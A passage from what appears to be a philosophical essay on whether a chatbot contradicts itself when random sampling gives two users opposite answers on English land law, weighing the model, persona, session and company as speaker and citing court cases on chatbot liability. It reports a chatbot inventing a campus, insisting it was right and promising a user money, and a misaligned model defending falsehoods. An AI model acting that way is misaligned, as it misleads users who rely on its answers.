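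When challenged, the model trained on in-character answers defended the old beliefs 14% of the time, while the misaligned model defended its falsehoods 56% of the time. A more thorough method of character training raised the scores by only 0.12, but that model defended the old beliefs 62% of the time. A persona can therefore defend a claim firmly even when the network's marking of it has barely changed.

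Other evidence suggests that ordinary role-play leaves much of the assistant in place. In *Many Are My Names*, Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026) broke a small model's activity into separate features. At the three depths they examined, the assistant shared 30, 44 and 24 features with personas the model was playing, such as an English teacher or a dog. It shared only 1, 7 and 4 with characters in stories the model was writing.

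Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, trained a probe to predict which tasks the assistant would choose. The same probe also predicted the choices of an evil persona with opposite preferences. This makes it harder to define a mind as the set of mechanisms behind one persona, because two personas might use the same mechanisms with different settings.

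### Different roles and different draws

Suppose Ana had been using a fantasy game whose system prompt told the model to play a medieval steward who thinks a handshake seals any bargain. The steward's answer of "binding" would conflict with the answer Ben got from the ordinary assistant, but this would be a poor example of self-contradiction. If the assistant were only playing a role, it would be no more committed to the steward's lines than an actor is to a character's. If the change went deeper, a different persona would be speaking.

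Some prompts that mention a role don't give the assistant this excuse. Lu and colleagues noticed that models told to be a lawyer typically still presented themselves as an AI that could offer legal help. Ana could reasonably take such an assistant's advice at face value.

In the original example, neither Ana nor Ben set up a role, and their sessions received identical text. Commercial models don't normally change identity between sessions the way Graham and colleagues' insecure-code model did. If only the random draws differed, neither a change of character nor a difference in what the users said can explain the incompatible answers. Answers that differ only by chance are therefore the strongest case for saying that the persona contradicts itself. Anyone who disagrees has to argue that Ana and Ben were talking to two assistants with the same character.

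### Does the assistant have a view about house sales?

A company can describe the character it wants without giving it an opinion on every subject. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which the AI company Anthropic uses in training, describes the "values and behavior" Anthropic intends for its chatbot Claude. Those values and behaviour don't determine a view on English property law. Two equally honest and patient solicitors can disagree about whether a sale of land needs a signature, and both answers about the handshake deal would fit the same character. If the persona consisted only of its values and manner, neither answer could express its view, because it wouldn't have one.

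Beckmann and Butlin's definition includes more than that. The mechanisms behind the assistant's behaviour presumably include whatever brings up the 1989 Act in some sessions and the general rule about spoken contracts in others. As with the weights, the fourteen-to-six split could then mean that the assistant thinks the agreement isn't binding, that it has a credence of 0.3, or that it has two fragmented beliefs. Making the persona the speaker rules out role-play but doesn't settle which of these is right.

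The character affects how the assistant ought to answer. An honest adviser who isn't sure of the law should say so. If the assistant was unsure, both flat answers were out of character, including the true one that Ben got. Even an assistant with no view could be committed to what it told them, since a commitment doesn't require a belief.

The assistant clearly has a default position on some other subjects. In *Do LLMs have core beliefs?*, Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla (2026) tried to talk sixteen models out of five basic claims: that the Earth is round, that the Moon landings happened, that evolution is true, that Madrid is the capital of Spain and that 2 + 2 = 4. Eight of the models were available in October 2025, and the other eight were their successors from February 2026. Over twenty scripted turns, the researchers offered no new evidence about the claims. They appealed to friendship, questioned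 whether a language model can know anything, and used the model's earlier concessions against it.

Every model gave way at some point. Some newer models resisted appeals to friendship that had worked on older ones, but they still gave way to arguments about knowledge. Typically, a model first conceded that its confidence was only a product of its training, then withdrew the claim itself. Sokol and colleagues observe that models held on while they had a rebuttal and gave way when they ran out. A person might instead admit that they can't answer the argument and still maintain that two and two are four.

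This doesn't show that the models give up basic claims easily. Sokol and colleagues counted a model as giving up a claim even if it only suspended judgement, and only in one of five runs. If a model had a 10% chance of doing this at a particular turn, it would happen at least once in five runs 41% of the time, and the script had twenty turns. They also didn't test the script on people.

The models at first firmly rejected the false claims, so the assistant does seem to have views, though a long argument can weaken them. But its answers about the house sale conflict before anyone has argued. A speaker who is steady about the shape of the Earth but confused about land law is quite like an ordinary person with one confused opinion. This makes it easier to treat the assistant as one speaker, and therefore as one that contradicts itself.

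### Dr Watson's wound

Perhaps "the assistant" is a character in the way Dr Watson is. In *A Study in Scarlet*, Arthur Conan Doyle has Watson say that a bullet hit him in the shoulder during the Afghan war. In *The Sign of the Four*, Watson says that a bullet went through his leg. Conan Doyle probably forgot where he had put the wound, though a reader could suppose that there were two bullets. The stories are inconsistent, but it is less clear that Watson contradicts himself, even though he narrates both.

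Mallory's theory in *Fictionalism about Chatbots* (2023) can be applied to both Watson and the assistant. Mallory argues that a chatbot's outputs are literally meaningless, because existing chatbots don't intend to communicate anything or follow the conventions of a language. Users make sense of the outputs through make-believe, treating them as the words of a fictional character. In this theory, a claim is fictional if the game calls for players to imagine it.

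It is fictional that Watson contradicts himself only if a game calls for readers to imagine one man giving both reports. Neither book calls for this on its own. Someone who reads the whole series as a single memoir might imagine it, and would then have a careless narrator. Similarly, Ana and Ben each play their own game, and the assistant is consistent in both. If they compared answers and treated the assistant as one character, it would be fictional that this character had contradicted itself, though nobody would literally have asserted anything.

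Mallory's characters can also outlast a model. Mallory points out that Siri stayed the same character while the software underneath changed. A fictional assistant could therefore contradict itself by giving one answer before an update and the opposite answer after it. Beckmann and Butlin's model-persona couldn't contradict itself this way if the update brought in a new model, because that persona belongs to one model's mechanisms.

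The comparison with Watson fails because the 1989 Act settles whether Ana's agreement is binding, while nothing outside the stories settles where the bullet went. Mallory allows for this difference, noting that people also use make-believe to learn about the real world, as they do with a pocket calculator. We treat its display as an answer to our question, although the calculator doesn't understand numerals. If it showed 4 for 2 + 2 and later showed 5, we would stop trusting it, but we wouldn't think it had changed its mind. On this account, Ana and Ben have likewise found a fault in an instrument.

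Mallory meant the theory to cover only the chatbots of 2023, and allowed that later systems might have the intentions those lacked. The evidence that newer models plan ahead and have something like credences weakens the argument from missing intentions, but it doesn't obviously answer the argument from conventions. Mallory reports one version of that argument, on which an assertion requires a speaker who could choose to say something it doesn't believe.

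### Characters that exist only in a conversation

Keeling and Street also start from characters, but they deny that the characters in chats are a special case of fictional ones. They imagine two friends, Roberta and Callum, playing the role-playing game Dungeons & Dragons. Roberta plays a ruthless queen. Callum can predict what the queen will do from her desire for order at court, but he can do equally well by thinking about Roberta, who wants to keep the game going. By thinking about Roberta, he can also explain the moments when she steps out of the role. He therefore doesn't need to suppose that the queen has a mind of her own.

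Keeling and Street argue that no one stands behind the chatbot's assistant character, because the model has no unified psychology apart from the characters it produces, and that the character's own beliefs and desires therefore best explain its behaviour. They contrast the assistant with Wilson, the volleyball that a stranded man befriends in the film *Cast Away*. Two castaways would have no reason to agree about what Wilson wanted, because the ball never does anything to prove either of them wrong, but two users who disagree about what the assistant will say can check by asking it.

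They add that a character profile stored in the weights is "merely potential" until a conversation brings it out. Each of the twenty sessions would therefore have its own character, and no character would contradict itself. Even a single conversation may contain more than one character. Keeling and Street think that a character can survive gradual change, as a child survives growing up, but that a prompt that changes it suddenly may replace it with another.

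Their own test for minds, efficient prediction, could count against this way of counting. Someone who had read nineteen of the sessions could predict a good deal about the twentieth by assuming it would involve the same assistant, with the same manner and a 70% chance of saying "not binding". This is more efficient because it requires a description of one character rather than twenty.

Keeling and Street can answer that a mind continues only if its later states develop from its earlier ones, so a repeated pattern is not enough. If a user scolds the assistant for being condescending, it may apologise more readily for the rest of the conversation. Nothing that happens in Ana's session affects Ben's in this way.

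Beckmann and Butlin found a mechanism for such links within a conversation. They took a chat in which a Qwen model had come to present itself as conscious, and altered only the stored internal activity from its earlier replies, leaving the text unchanged. They then asked each version ten times who it was. The unaltered model called itself a "ghost in the machine" every time, while the altered one always said it was a language model. This was a preliminary test on one model, but it suggests that a persona persists partly through activity that doesn't carry over to a new session.

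A defender of the single assistant can reply that the solicitor who forgets Monday's conversation has also lost such links, but is still bound by her advice. Her body still connects her to it. The assistant has no body, but the mechanisms that produced Ana's answer are still running when Ben asks his question. Whether the persona contradicts itself depends on whether those mechanisms can connect the assistant to the answer it gave Ana, as the solicitor's body connects her to her advice.

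## If the company answers for its product, does the company contradict itself?

The company is better equipped than the other candidates to hold a commitment. It still exists when Ben asks his question, it may well have Ana's conversation on file, and it has staff who could send her a correction. If it is committed to what its chatbot told each of them, it meets all four conditions for self-contradiction. But nobody at the company wrote either answer, and probably nobody there has read them, so we need a reason to think the company is committed to them.

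### Speaking through a machine

One reason to look to the company is that the chatbot may be unable to assert anything itself. *AI assertion* (Butlin and Viebahn, 2025) sets two requirements for assertion. An entity's outputs must have a descriptive function, roughly meaning that they are supposed to be true or informative, and the people it talks to must be able to sanction it. A model trained only to predict text lacks the descriptive function. Further training for correctness may supply it, but Butlin and Viebahn argue that nobody can yet sanction a language model.

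As Williams and Bayne explain the argument, a speaker can be sanctioned only if hearers keep track of its credibility, it is sensitive to this, and losing credibility is bad for it. People do keep track of how reliable a chatbot is, and training on human ratings may make a model sensitive to people's verdicts. But Butlin and Viebahn see little reason to think that current chatbots have interests, so a loss of credibility isn't bad for them. They imagine a thermometer with a button for reporting wrong readings. After enough presses, it cleans and recalibrates itself, but it still doesn't seem to assert anything, and pressing the button doesn't seem to sanction it.

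A speaker may not need to have interests in order to assert something. A dying man with no further use for his reputation can still assert that he buried money in the garden. Butlin and Viebahn could reply that he is at least the kind of being that has something to lose. If they are right, the chatbot made no assertions in the twenty sessions and so can't have contradicted itself. The company, however, meets their requirement, because users compare its products with those of its rivals, it pays attention to what users think, and it loses money when they leave.

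Perhaps the company asserts things through the chatbot, an idea called proxy assertion. Butlin and Viebahn distinguish two kinds. When a spokesman reads out a script, his employer makes the assertion, but a spokesman who is free to interpret makes his own assertions about what his employer believes.

If the chatbot is a conduit, the company told Ana "binding" and Ben "not binding", and it contradicted itself just as the solicitor did. But the company never wrote a script about English land law for the chatbot to relay. If the chatbot has an interpreter's freedom, its answer to Ana means "the company thinks your agreement is binding", and its answer to Ben means "the company thinks your agreement is not binding". The chatbot is then an unreliable spokesman, but the company hasn't necessarily contradicted itself. It may have no opinion about handshake deals, in which case all twenty reports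 of its opinion are false, even though fourteen of the answers are right about the law.

Williams and Bayne find neither kind satisfactory. Treating a chatbot as a conduit ignores how much it contributes to a conversation, while a spokesman who interprets needs the very abilities that sceptics say chatbots lack. They also doubt that there is anyone for the chatbot to speak for in most chats. A police department that uses an AI system to issue traffic fines can stand behind every fine, but a company that sells a general-purpose chatbot hasn't endorsed in advance everything the chatbot might generate.

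### What the chatbot owes its hearer

Löhr (2025), in *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps*, objects that the proxy view misses what a speaker owes a particular hearer. Löhr imagines a future version of Alexa, Amazon's voice assistant, that runs a household and keeps learning after the sale. If a user orders chocolate through it and socks arrive, Amazon owes the user an apology, and Alexa is only a go-between. But if Alexa wrongly reports that the sun is shining, Löhr thinks it would be inappropriate to hold Amazon responsible. If such errors went on for months, Amazon would have to answer for a defective product, but not for each remark.

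The user still expects someone to answer for the remark about the sun, and the chatbot doesn't seem able to. Löhr calls this a "speech act responsibility gap". He would rather broaden our notion of responsibility to include chatbots than conclude that they never say anything.

On this view, the company doesn't contradict itself about the house sale. It supplied a product that gave six wrong answers in twenty, which is a quality problem, like a kettle that sometimes fails to boil. The commitments to Ana and Ben belong to the chatbot, which still leaves the question of whether "the chatbot" means the session, the persona or the weights.

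Löhr's case depends heavily on learning after the sale, which Amazon can't control. But the house-sale chatbot has fixed weights, and the company chose its temperature. The company can't foresee that Ana in particular will read "yes", but it could find out that about 30% of users will by asking its chatbot the question a few hundred times.

Williams and Bayne propose a middle category, proto-assertion. A toddler who answers a question about her day with "zoo!" is doing something like asserting that she went to the zoo. But she may only half understand her words, has little idea of what her listener knows, and has no reputation to lose. They think current chatbots also fall into this category, but with a different mix of abilities. For example, chatbots are much better than toddlers at defending a claim.

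This suggests that the twenty answers carry less than full commitment. If a toddler tells her father "zoo!" and her grandmother "park!", the answers are incompatible, but it would be odd to accuse her of contradicting herself. A chatbot comes closest to full assertion within a single conversation, where it can explain, defend and withdraw what it said. A conflict within Ana's session is therefore closer to real self-contradiction than one between her session and Ben's. But calling the answers proto-assertions doesn't settle how many speakers made them or whether the company owes Ana anything further.

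### An airline with two answers

Courts have had to decide who is responsible for what a chatbot says without settling whether it can make assertions. The best-known example is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. On the day his grandmother died in November 2022, Jake Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight. The website's chatbot replied that the airline offered reduced bereavement fares, and that customers who had already travelled could apply for one within 90 days of the ticket's issue.

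The words "bereavement fares" in the reply linked to another page of the website. According to that page, the policy didn't cover requests made after the journey. Moffatt relied on the chatbot, paid full price for flights in both directions and then applied for the reduction. After months of emails, an employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but pointed out that it had also provided the link.

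Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". It held that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and the airline was responsible for everything there. A customer had no reason to trust the linked page more than the chatbot, or to check one against the other. Moffatt won 650.88 Canadian dollars in damages, plus interest and fees.

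The two statements fit the definition of self-contradiction well. They concerned the same policy and were on one company's website at the same time, and the airline had withdrawn neither. Both reached the same customer, unlike the answers Ana and Ben got. But the conflict was between two channels, a chatbot and a web page, not between two samples from one chatbot. Nothing in the decision shows that another customer would have received a different reply. Air Canada gave no information about how the chatbot worked, so it may not have used a language model.

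The tribunal also did not need to find that the airline had contradicted itself. It upheld a claim of negligent misrepresentation, which requires a duty of care, a misleading statement made carelessly, reasonable reliance on it and a resulting loss. Moffatt could have proved all of that even if the chatbot's reply had contained no link. His case was easier than Ana's would be, because an airline decides its own refund policy and can be expected to know it, whereas the company behind Ana's chatbot has no special authority on English land law.

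### Whose statement is it?

German courts have since treated AI output as the company's own statement. In August 2025 Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, posted on the social network X that the federal government provided a large share of the campaign group Campact's funding. Campact denied taking any state money. Hamburg's regional court, LG Hamburg (2025), banned the claim in an interim order. It held that xAI had adopted the statement by presenting it on Grok's account, and that readers would take it as fact, partly because Grok described its posts as fact-based. The case did not fully test the argument, because xAI had an opportunity to respond but offered nothing to support the claim.

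A case against Google comes closer to the house-sale example, because similar searches produced conflicting texts. In January 2026, people who searched for a Munich publisher's name with the German word for "scam" saw an AI-written overview that began with "yes" and linked the publisher to dubious firms. After the publisher complained, searches produced an overview that warned readers not to confuse the publisher with one of those firms. Google argued that the overviews only summarised other people's web pages, and that the disputed text no longer appeared.

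Munich's regional court, LG München I (2026), granted most of the injunction. It held that the overviews were Google's own statements, because they answered the question with their own wording and structure and made connections found on none of the linked pages. It also noted that only Google could influence the algorithms. Changing the text did not retract the January version for people who had already read it, so Google might have been committed to both versions at once, though to different readers. The court didn't have to consider this, because it was protecting the publisher's reputation rather than the readers.

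A third German ruling concerns a beauty clinic whose chatbot told visitors that its two managing directors were medical specialists. The clinic's website itself had never described them that way, according to the judgment published by the consumer association Verbraucherzentrale NRW. The Higher Regional Court of Hamm attributed the chatbot's replies to the clinic as its own conduct, as the law firm Härting's *A chatbot gone astray* reports. CMS's *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V. v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026) lists the ruling as not final in June 2026, with permission to appeal to Germany's Federal Court of Justice.

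A Chinese court reached the opposite result in December 2025, ruling against a user named Liang. He had asked a general-purpose chatbot about university admissions, and Sixth Tone, a Chinese news outlet, reports that it invented a campus. When he objected, the chatbot insisted that it was right, promised him 100,000 yuan if it was wrong, and suggested that he take the matter to the Hangzhou Internet Court, which he did.

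CTILS's *Chinese AI Service Provider Found Not Liable for Generating AI "Hallucinations"* (2026) reports that the court held the promise didn't express the company's will, because the chatbot was not the company's agent, representative or messenger. It also found that Liang couldn't reasonably rely on the promise, because AI output is uncertain and probabilistic. The court found the company not at fault, since it had displayed clear warnings and used standard methods to improve accuracy, and found that Liang hadn't shown an actual loss.

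Part of the difference comes from who sued. Campact and the publisher complained about what a chatbot had told other people, and no warning to users could have protected their reputations. Liang was a user who had seen the warnings. Ana is a user too, so a company defending against her claim would probably prefer the Hangzhou ruling. She could answer that, unlike Liang, she lost money, and that Moffatt was also a user and won.

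None of these rulings proves that a company asserts what its chatbot generates. A landlord may have to pay for a roof tile that falls on a passer-by, though he hasn't asserted anything. The German rulings are more relevant to the philosophical question than the Canadian one, because they depend on whose statement it was. But a court may attribute a statement to a company mainly because somebody needs a remedy. LG München I gave this as one of its reasons. The publisher couldn't have sued the linked websites instead of Google, because none of them had made the claim.

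### Does a warning cancel the commitment?

The company's strongest defence is that it asserted neither answer. Near the box where Ana typed her question, there was probably a warning that the chatbot can make mistakes. If that warning means the company puts nothing forward as true, its users received samples of text rather than claims, and samples can differ without anyone contradicting themselves.

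But someone can admit that they might be wrong and still make a claim. An author may write in her preface that the book surely contains errors, which gives readers a reason to be careful but no way to know which page to ignore. She still asserts what is on each page, and a reader who finds that page 40 contradicts page 212 has a fair complaint.

American libel law is similar, according to *Large Libel Models*, a post on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy. A newspaper that accuses a man of a crime can't escape liability by adding that the report might be inaccurate. Labeling the text as fiction may well prevent liability, because then nobody is presenting the accusation as fact. Chatbot companies don't use that label, and the post suggests that doing so would be a poor business model.

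How a company advertises its chatbot also matters. In *Do large language models have a legal duty to tell the truth?*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell compare companies' warnings from 2023 and 2024 with their descriptions of the products. Microsoft promoted its Bing chatbot with "Get an actual answer", while telling users elsewhere to check the facts before making decisions. Google recommended a button for double-checking Gemini's answers, then warned that the double-check could be mistaken too. Counsel's *Chatbots duty of care* argues that, in English negligence law, what a provider is responsible for will depend heavily on how it presents the chatbot. A provider that sells an "intelligent assistant" arguably offers a service comparable to a human secretary's.

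Google tried the defence from warnings in Munich, arguing that users know they have to check AI-generated information against the links. LG München I compared the overview to the front page of a newspaper, which has to answer for a complete statement there even if the article inside would correct it. The court added that the overviews would lose much of their usefulness if everyone had to check every link. This seems the right test of disclaimers in general, because a company can't easily tell users to rely on an answer for convenience and then, when they complain, say they shouldn't have relied on it.

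A disclaimer does remove the company's commitment to an answer when it changes what the company is offering. Suppose a law school runs a chatbot that gives deliberately unreliable advice for students to correct, and labels every reply as an exercise. Nobody presents the advice as true, so a 14/6 split in its answers would be harmless and perhaps useful.

A more specific warning could also remove the contradiction by changing what the company claims. If every reply stated the 70/30 split, the company would be telling Ana and Ben the same thing. The usual warning can't do this, and since it is identical under all twenty replies, it gives Ana no sign that she is one of the six.

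### The developer and the business that uses the model

The company that trains a model is often not the one whose name the user sees. Air Canada and the beauty clinic each answered for the chatbot on their own website, whoever had built it. The law firm DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) concludes that such businesses may not be able to put all the blame on a developer or vendor. Schneier on Security's *If an AI Chatbot Misleads You, Who Is to Blame?* (2026) argues that the law should treat an AI agent as the agent of whoever deploys it. If a company's human agent signs a contract in its name, the contract binds the company, and according to the essay there is no reason to make an exception for software.

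Suppose Ana asked her question on an estate agent's website and Ben asked his on a bank's, and both businesses use the same model. If each business answers for its own chatbot, the estate agent is committed to the answer "binding" and the bank to "not binding". The businesses disagree, but neither has contradicted itself. The developer supplied the weights for both chatbots, but it presented neither answer to a customer under its own name. It is more like the publisher of a legal textbook that two firms have read differently, except that the developer's product also wrote the advice.

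In the original example, all twenty people used one product, so only one company deployed it. If that company also trained the model, as xAI and Google did theirs, it has no other company to blame. If another company trained the model, that developer may share the responsibility. AB 316, a 2025 California law, bars anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defense that the system caused the harm autonomously. DLA Piper notes that defendants can still dispute how much of the fault is theirs. A developer could reasonably be responsible for a known tendency to get land law wrong, and the estate agent for telling Ana that her agreement was binding.

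### One policy for everyone who asks

A company decides how its product will respond to everybody, through its choice of training, system prompt and temperature, but it doesn't decide what to tell Ana in particular. One could therefore say that its only act was to release a product that answers this question "no" 70% of the time and "yes" 30%. On this policy reading, the company is responsible for the whole distribution of replies, and a single distribution can't be inconsistent with itself.

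Anthropic's constitution for Claude contains part of this idea. Because Claude usually can't verify who is writing, the constitution suggests imagining the full range of people who might plausibly send a message and asking which response policy would be best overall. This helps when, for example, someone asks about a dangerous chemical, since most people who ask are curious or careful and a few mean harm. But the advice is to choose one good policy for a varied group. It doesn't support giving opposite answers to the same factual question, such as whether the handshake deal is binding, because everyone who asks needs to know that it isn't.

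Random replies can be sensible when the question is what to do. A chatbot might send 70% of tourists to one restaurant and 30% to another so that neither runs out of tables, and both recommendations can be good. A newspaper that printed "the polls close at eight" in 70% of its copies and "the polls close at ten" in the rest would also be following a single, consistent plan, but it would still have told its readers two incompatible things.

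The policy reading therefore doesn't clear the company, and it weakens one of the company's excuses. Löhr's argument relied on the company's inability to control particular replies. With twenty users, the expected number who read "binding" is six, with a standard deviation of about 2, so the actual number could easily be four or eight. With a million users, the expected number is 300,000 and the standard deviation is √(1,000,000 × 0.7 × 0.3), or about 458. A company that knew the rate could be 97% sure that the actual number was within 1,000 of 300,000, even though it couldn't identify any of those users.

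But the company may not know the rate. Nobody can test every question users might ask, and the company can infer little about handshake deals from a good average. LG München I considered the possibility that a company has to check a particular statement only after someone reports it, and found that Google had not responded adequately even then. A similar rule might suit Ana and Ben's case. Before anyone complains, the company has released a product with a fault it doesn't know about. Once Ben sends it both answers, the company can measure how often the chatbot gives each one. If it then leaves the product alone, it is choosing to give some users one answer and some the other.

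### A different speaker for each complaint?

Perhaps we don't need to treat the same thing as the speaker for every purpose. Ana can go to the company for the cost of her survey, and to her session for reasons or a retraction. An engineer who wants to prevent the incompatible answers will look at the weights, and a user deciding whether to trust the assistant tomorrow will want to know about the persona. We already treat a bank and its clerks in much the same way.

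This would explain why people disagree so readily about the twenty answers, since they may have different complaints in mind. It also seems better suited to the law than to the question of what a chatbot believes. We can decide who should pay for a survey, but treating two sessions as one doesn't make them share a belief.

The danger is that a company will choose whichever speaker is convenient. It could advertise one assistant that knows and remembers its users, then tell Ana that her session was separate from the others. It could tell Ben that the fault lies in weights it licensed from somebody else. Air Canada tried something like this when it denied liability for what the chatbot on its website had told a customer.

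Letting the complaint determine the bearer would prevent some of this. The company couldn't answer a claim for money by arguing about whether two sessions were the same speaker, and AB 316 already rules out one version of that reply. Courts could also hold a company to its advertising. If it invites people to treat the assistant as one adviser, Ana and Ben can fairly expect the company to answer for the assistant as one adviser.

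Users could also exploit a free choice of speaker. Ben got a correct answer and may have lost nothing, but he could name the company as the speaker just to have an inconsistency to complain about. A fair rule would have to settle who counts as the speaker for each kind of complaint before either side knew whom the rule would favour.
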